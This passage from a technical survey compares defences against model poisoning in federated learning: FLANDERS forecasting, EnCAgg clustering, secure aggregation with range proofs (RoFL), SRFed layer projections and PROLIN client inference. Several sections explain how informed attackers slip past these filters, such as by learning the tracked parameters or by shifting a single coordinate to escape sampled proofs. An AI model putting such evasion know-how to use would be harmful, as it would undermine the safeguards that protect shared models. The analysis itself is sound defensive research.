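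Step 4 also lets a client rejoin the training once it behaves honestly again. The server has nothing to forecast from in the first round, so it needs another defence, such as the trimmed mean. If that defence lets a poisoned model through, the client's later poisoned models may look consistent with its earlier ones.

The matrix $A$ has $d^2$ entries, nearly 40 billion for the digit network, so the server tracks only 500 randomly chosen parameters. With 100 clients, $A$ and $B$ together still have 260,000 entries, and the short history used in the experiments provides at most 100,000 numbers for fitting them. Many pairs of matrices would fit that history equally well, so it is hard to say how much of the filter's success comes from accurate forecasting.

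In the main tests, 100 clients with heterogeneous data all took part in every round, and the attacker chose again each round which clients to corrupt. When 20% of clients were malicious, FLANDERS caught every malicious client and flagged no honest one in three of the four attacks, on all four image datasets. Against the fourth attack, it caught 100% of malicious clients on photographs in a hundred classes and 58% on photographs in ten classes, but only 13% on digits and on clothing images. Discarding 20 clients at random would have caught 20% on average.

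When 80% of clients were malicious, the FLANDERS filter separated malicious from honest clients perfectly in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. On digits, plain averaging reached an accuracy of 75% to 84% with the filter and 11% to 21% without it. However, precision equals the detection rate in every result, which happens when the server discards exactly as many clients as are malicious. Gabrielli and colleagues therefore seem to have given the filter that number in their tests, although they say it doesn't need it.

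They also tested attackers who knew about the filter, with five malicious clients among 20. When the attackers had to guess which parameters the server tracked, FLANDERS changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points with plain averaging and improved it by up to 6 points with Multi-Krum. When they knew the parameters, the filter did harm:

| Accuracy against fully informed attackers | Digits | Clothing images | Photographs, ten classes |
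|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 78% | 68% | 25% |
| Plain averaging with FLANDERS | 65% | 61% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 86% | 68% | 23% |
| Multi-Krum with FLANDERS | 73% | 60% | 10% |

With the filter, the photograph model did no better than guessing. The malicious models matched the forecast more closely than honest ones did, so the server kept them and discarded honest clients. Gabrielli and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic, but it shows that the defence depends on keeping the choice of parameters secret. Choosing a new random sample of parameters each round might help, provided the server stores enough past updates to forecast them.

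Tracking so few parameters also limits which attacks FLANDERS can detect. A sample of 500 from the digit network has only a 0.25% chance of including any given coordinate, so an attack on one feature would almost always escape. Gabrielli and colleagues argue that the choice of parameters matters little because an untargeted attack should leave traces on all of them, and the filter did as well with 100 parameters as with 500. FLANDERS is thus a defence against attacks that alter every feature.

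The filter also depends on the server selecting the same clients often. In *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*, an earlier version of the paper, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023) advise using it with tens to hundreds of clients. With thousands or millions of phones, the server rarely selects the same one twice in a row, so the filter bases most scores on the distance from the shared model instead.

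### Poisoning that comes and goes

A malicious client may behave honestly in some rounds to build up trust, so the number of poisoned updates changes from round to round. EnCAgg, from May 2026, addresses this case. It doesn't compare clients with their own past. Instead, it groups the clients afresh in every round and relies on a few clients that the server knows to be honest:

1. The server uses principal component analysis to reduce each update to two numbers, so that every client becomes a point on a plane.
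2. It sorts the distances between the known honest clients and takes a fairly short one, about a fifth of the way up the list, as its radius.
3. It groups points that have enough neighbours within that radius. This method, DBSCAN, needs no fixed number of groups and can leave isolated points ungrouped.
4. It treats the group that contains the reference clients, or lies nearest to them, as honest. It removes members more than three radii from every known honest client and keeps the isolated points for a second look.
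5. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and the server groups everything again. Isolated clients that the artificial points connect to the honest group rejoin it, and the server discards the rest.
6. The server averages the full updates of the clients that remain.

Only the small neural network carries anything over from earlier rounds, since the server keeps training it. If nobody attacks in a round, the server doesn't have to discard one of two groups, as it would with k-means.

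The table shows accuracy on the photographs under the 2019 attack. The percentages are upper limits, since each malicious client could also send an honest update. FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server computes from its own trusted data, and FLGuardian groups clients separately for each layer.

| | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
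| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

When 10% of clients are malicious, FLGuardian does almost as well as EnCAgg. EnCAgg's large advantage appears at 60%, where most of the other methods fail because they need an honest majority. EnCAgg relies instead on a set of clients known to be honest, which helps considerably when only eight of the 20 clients in a round are honest. The comparison omits the simplest method that uses the same knowledge, which is to average the known honest clients' updates and ignore all others.

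The artificial points contribute little. In a test on news recommendation, performance fell by about 0.1 points without them, by 0.7 without the reduction to two numbers, and by 1.3 without either.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew EnCAgg's rules and could see the honest clients' updates. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, while the other methods fell to between 70% and 76% with 60%. The task was apparently digit recognition, since no method exceeded 83% on the photographs. EnCAgg's accuracy was about 3 points lower than against attackers who didn't know the defence, a much better result than FLANDERS achieved against its best-informed attackers. But the two tests used different attacks, and testing one informed attack doesn't rule out a stronger one.

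High dimension is a problem for EnCAgg too. The server evaluates each client using two numbers but averages all $d$ coordinates. The paper's bound on the distance between an accepted malicious update and an honest one contains a term that grows with $\sqrt d$.

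## Can features be checked when individual updates are hidden?

The tests described so far require the server to read each client's update, which can reveal training data, such as the words a person typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that the server needs only the sum of the updates to average them. Their protocol, secure aggregation, gives the server that sum and nothing else, so the server learns that someone typed a certain word but not who typed it.

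### How the masks cancel

In the simplest version, clients convert their values to whole numbers. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for each coordinate, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. All sums wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number below the limit.

Suppose the limit is 100 and three clients, A, B, and C, mask one coordinate. A and B share the number 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 55.

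| Client | True value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +37, +81 | 28 |
| B | 9 | −37, +55 | 27 |
| C (malicious) | 70 | −81, −55 | 34 |
| Sum | 89 | 0 | 89 |

C's value of 70 would stand out next to 10 and 9, but the server receives 34 from C and 28 and 27 from the others. Different masks would have turned true values of 30, 30 and 29 into the same three messages, so no test on this round's messages can tell the two cases apart.

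If C lost its connection before sending, the masks it shares with other clients would stay in the sum. Clients therefore split the secrets behind their masks into shares and distribute these among themselves, so that a large enough group can reconstruct the masks left by a missing client and remove them. Each client also adds a second mask of its own, which protects its update if its message is only late. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million coordinates, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each client shares masks with only a few others, which reduces the overhead of large rounds.

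The server can still test the combined model, but a bad result doesn't show which client caused it. In principle, cryptographic methods can compute a median or run a clustering method on hidden values, but they take a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that this is true even of comparing two hidden numbers, because the computation must take the same steps whatever the numbers are, or the steps would reveal something about them. Their system lets outsiders check that the server excluded outliers correctly, but the server sees every update. They thought that also hiding the updates from the server would be too much for one article.

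### Proving that a value is within bounds

A cheaper approach is to have each client prove that its hidden values are within limits. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built such a system on top of secure aggregation. It works in four steps:

1. The client sends a commitment for each coordinate. This is a code that hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later.
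2. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that each committed value is within the server's limits. The proof convinces the server of this fact and reveals nothing else about the value.
3. The server checks the proofs and rejects any client whose proof fails.
4. It adds up the commitments. The masks cancel, and the server recovers the sum of the values.

The client can also prove that the length of its whole update is below a limit, by committing to the square of every coordinate and proving that the sum of the squares is small enough. It must still prove that each coordinate is within a limit, because the arithmetic wraps around. For example, if numbers wrapped around at 97, the square of 10 would count as 3 instead of 100.

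A bound on each coordinate prevents one client from moving the average arbitrarily far, just as a range check on visible updates does. But when updates are hidden, the server learns from the clients' proofs only that each value is within its bound. It can't use the proofs to compute a median or measure how much honest clients' values vary, so it can't tell whether a value within the bound is unusual.

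Lycklama and colleagues let the server compare the lengths of hidden updates by having each client report the length of its own openly. The server sets the limit on update length at 1.5 times the median report. It doesn't need to verify the reports, since a minority of false ones can't move the median far. In their digit experiment, the limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 during training.

This test checks a single summary feature, and like other distance limits it allows a large change to one coordinate. In a model with 19,000 parameters, a client could make one coordinate about 200 times the typical size and still pass.

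The limit on update length worked well against some backdoors. It prevented one client among 30 or 40 from planting a backdoor in a single round by magnifying its update, which was possible without the limit. When one malicious client took part in every round, the attack success rate stayed below 10% for common kinds of image, but for rare ones, such as a 7 written with a crossbar, it reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs. Honest clients have few examples of rare images, so their updates do little to reverse the change.

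The protection also weakens as the share of malicious clients grows. On digits, the attack on common images almost always failed when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. Lycklama and colleagues consider such attackers unlikely in a system with hundreds of thousands of phones, where the server rarely picks the same client repeatedly, but that argument wouldn't apply to a group of twenty hospitals.

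### The cost of the proofs, and a gap for one-feature attacks

The table shows the average time per training round with 48 clients, in seconds. Asterisks mark extrapolated times.

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | Proof for every coordinate | Proof for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 | 122 | 20 |
| Photographs, small network | 62,000 | 2 | 251 | 38 |
| Photographs, larger network | 273,000 | 21 | 2,216* | 131 |
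| Text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,386* | 1,114 |

Clients also sent about 25 times as much data as with secure aggregation alone. Accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point.

In the last column, the server asks for proofs for only a random sample of coordinates, which it picks after the clients have committed to their values. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must break the limit on at least 0.5% of coordinates, and they accept a one in 100 million chance of missing it. For a model with 262,000 parameters, the server then needs to check only about 3,700 coordinates, or 1.4% of the total.

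A client that breaks the limit on just one coordinate would escape this check 98.6% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an attack through so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated. That is plausible for a backdoor but less obvious for an attacker who only wants to lower accuracy, though an operator would probably notice that damage. Checking only some coordinates doesn't work for the limit on length, because a single unchecked coordinate could wrap around and make the whole proof worthless.

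More recent systems have mostly made this kind of check more reliable. With RoFL, a client that uses inconsistent masks can force the server to abandon the round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that completes the round anyway, in three exchanges between server and clients, as long as few enough clients are malicious or drop out. Its overhead estimates allow for up to 5% of clients being malicious and up to 5% dropping out. A malicious client can then only submit a false value within the permitted range, which is still enough to cause the small shifts described in the previous section.

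Proofs can cover more than an update's size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) says a client can prove that it ran a training step correctly. Such a proof would rule out updates that a client wrote directly instead of training, but a client that trains correctly on false labels would still pass.

### Comparing layers instead of coordinates

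Another option is to reveal a few numbers about each update and compare clients on those. Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, uses functional encryption, in which a special key decrypts the result of one calculation but not the data that went into it. For each layer $l$ of client $i$'s model $W_i$, the server obtains

$$V_i^{(l)}=\frac{\langle W_i^{(l)},\,W^{(l)}\rangle}{\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert},$$

where $W$ is the current shared model. The numerator multiplies the two layers coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The result measures how far the client's layer extends in the direction of the shared one. A model with five layers gives the server five features per client.

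The server groups clients on these features with k-means and measures how closely the members of each group agree in direction. It discards the group that agrees least and averages the rest, still without decrypting any single model. The server therefore always discards one group, even when nobody attacks. Lu expects malicious models to be more scattered than honest ones, whereas FedTrident assumes that clients with the same false labels send similar updates. Which assumption holds probably depends on whether the malicious clients work together.

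Lu reports accuracy and attack success rates, but no detection or false alarm rates. The tests used 20 clients with heterogeneous data. When half of the clients labelled 0s as 4s and the digit data was very uneven, SRFed's model still classified 70% of 0s correctly, while the models of six other methods classified almost none correctly. Those six models still had overall accuracy above 80%, so the problem would not have been visible from overall accuracy alone. On photographs with moderately uneven data, SRFed classified at least 70% of the attacked class correctly with up to 50% of clients malicious. With more uneven data, its results got steadily worse as the share of malicious clients rose, but they were still better than those of the other methods.

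SRFed took 28.7 hours in total to train the digit model. ShieldFL, an older system that also filters encrypted updates, took 67.7 hours, and ESB-FL, which encrypts updates but doesn't filter them, took 36.7. SRFed takes 28 seconds to encrypt one model, compared with 2.5 for ESB-FL, but its faster decryption saves more time than this loses. Lu gives no time for training without encryption, so it is unclear how much time encryption adds overall.

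A projection loses detail because it captures only changes along the direction of the shared model. Suppose a layer has two weights, which are (3, 4) in the shared model. A client that sends (3, 4) has a projection of 5. A client that sends (7, 1) also has a projection of 5, since $(7\cdot3+1\cdot4)/5=5$, although both of its weights are far from those in the shared model.

A shift of $\delta$ on coordinate $j$ changes the projection by $\delta\,w_j/\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert$, where $w_j$ is the shared model's value for that coordinate. In the final layer of AUROR's traffic-sign network, which has 2,795 parameters, the typical factor is $1/\sqrt{2795}$, or about 0.019. If honest values vary independently and equally across coordinates, the projection has the same spread as a single coordinate. An attack on one feature would then need to shift it by about 53 times that spread to move the projection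 by one spread. Lu describes the method as capturing fine-grained anomalies. It is finer than a single score for the whole model, but much coarser than a test on each coordinate.

### Identifying clients from the sums

The server can also learn about individual clients without any extra information from them, because different clients take part in each round. Suppose clients A, B and C take part two at a time, and their values for a feature add up to 2 for A and B, 11 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. These sums add up to 24 and count each client twice, so the total for all three clients is 12. C's value must be 10, and A and B must each have a value of 1.

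Real updates change from round to round, so the server needs more rounds and a statistical fit. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) tested a method called PROLIN:

1. The server uses data of its own to produce examples of honest and poisoned updates for each round.
2. It trains a simple classifier to separate them. The classifier's core is a weighted sum of the coordinates, which serves as the feature.
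3. It applies the same weights to the sum of the clients' updates. Because the feature is a weighted sum, this gives the sum of the clients' features.
4. It uses the list of participants in each round to estimate which clients most probably sent poisoned updates.

The main tests had 50 clients, five of them malicious, with ten taking part in each of 300 rounds. The malicious clients either reversed their updates or trained to increase the model's error. On images of digits and clothing, PROLIN's F1 score for detecting malicious clients, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, reached about 0.8 within 80 to 100 rounds. A server that catches four of the five malicious clients and wrongly flags one honest client would get that score.

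By then, the attack has been under way for many rounds. Any such method needs at least as many rounds as there are clients, which excludes systems with millions of phones. Accuracy also fell when the number of clients rose to 100 and 200. Kerkouche and colleagues say that clients can be harder to identify if they poison only some rounds. The server must also know which attack to look for and have suitable data, which in these tests was a tenth of the original training set.

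Each coordinate of the aggregate is also a weighted sum of the clients' values, so in principle the server could estimate every client's average value on that coordinate. If those averages stay constant and each client's values vary around its average by a spread of $\tau$, ordinary least squares over 300 rounds of ten clients would estimate each average with an error of about $0.45\tau$. The error would be $0.13\tau$ if the server saw the individual updates in all of those rounds, and $\tau$ if it saw them in only one. Given enough rounds, the server may therefore learn more about each client's average from securely aggregated updates than from a single round of individual updates.

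The method that helps detect poisoning also weakens privacy. Kerkouche and colleagues used it to identify which clients had a particular image in their training data, with F1 scores of up to 0.86, and concluded that secure aggregation gives very limited privacy in practice. Small datasets partly explain this result. In some of the photograph tests, each client held only 25 or 50 images, and identification became less accurate as datasets grew. Dataset size affected poisoning detection much less.

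### How privacy noise affects a test

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds random noise so that the result would be almost as likely if one person's data were different. If each client adds the noise before sending its update, as in AUROR's setting, the server can still compare clients, but only using the noisy values.

Suppose honest clients vary on a feature with a spread of $\sigma$, and each adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The variances add, so the new honest spread is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$. A shift of $\delta$ that used to be $\delta/\sigma$ honest spreads is now only

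$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}.$$

With noise of $s=2\sigma$, the honest spread grows to $2.24\sigma$, so a shift of $4\sigma$ shrinks from 4 times the honest spread to 1.8 times. At a 5% false alarm rate on 20 features, the max rule flags this one-feature attack 84% of the time without noise and 15% of the time with it. For the all-feature attack from the earlier comparison, which shifts each feature by $1.5\sigma$, the noise lowers the sum rule's detection rate from 99.6% to a little over a third.

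These figures apply only if malicious clients also add the noise. A client that leaves it out is even less likely to exceed the cut-off, but its values vary less than an honest client's. In the one-feature example, its squared deviations would add up to about 7 on average, compared with 20 for an honest client. Fewer than one honest client in 100 has a total that low, so the server should look for unusually small totals as well as large ones.

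Averaging a client's values over $T$ rounds reduces the noise to $s/\sqrt T$. If the honest spread comes from lasting differences between clients, averaging over 16 rounds reduces the spread in the example to $1.12\sigma$, and a repeated shift of $4\sigma$ is again 3.6 times the spread. But averaging also reveals the values the noise was meant to hide, so a system that trains for more rounds needs more noise in each round to keep the same privacy guarantee. Lycklama and colleagues consider the noise needed to hide individual updates too damaging to accuracy for many uses.
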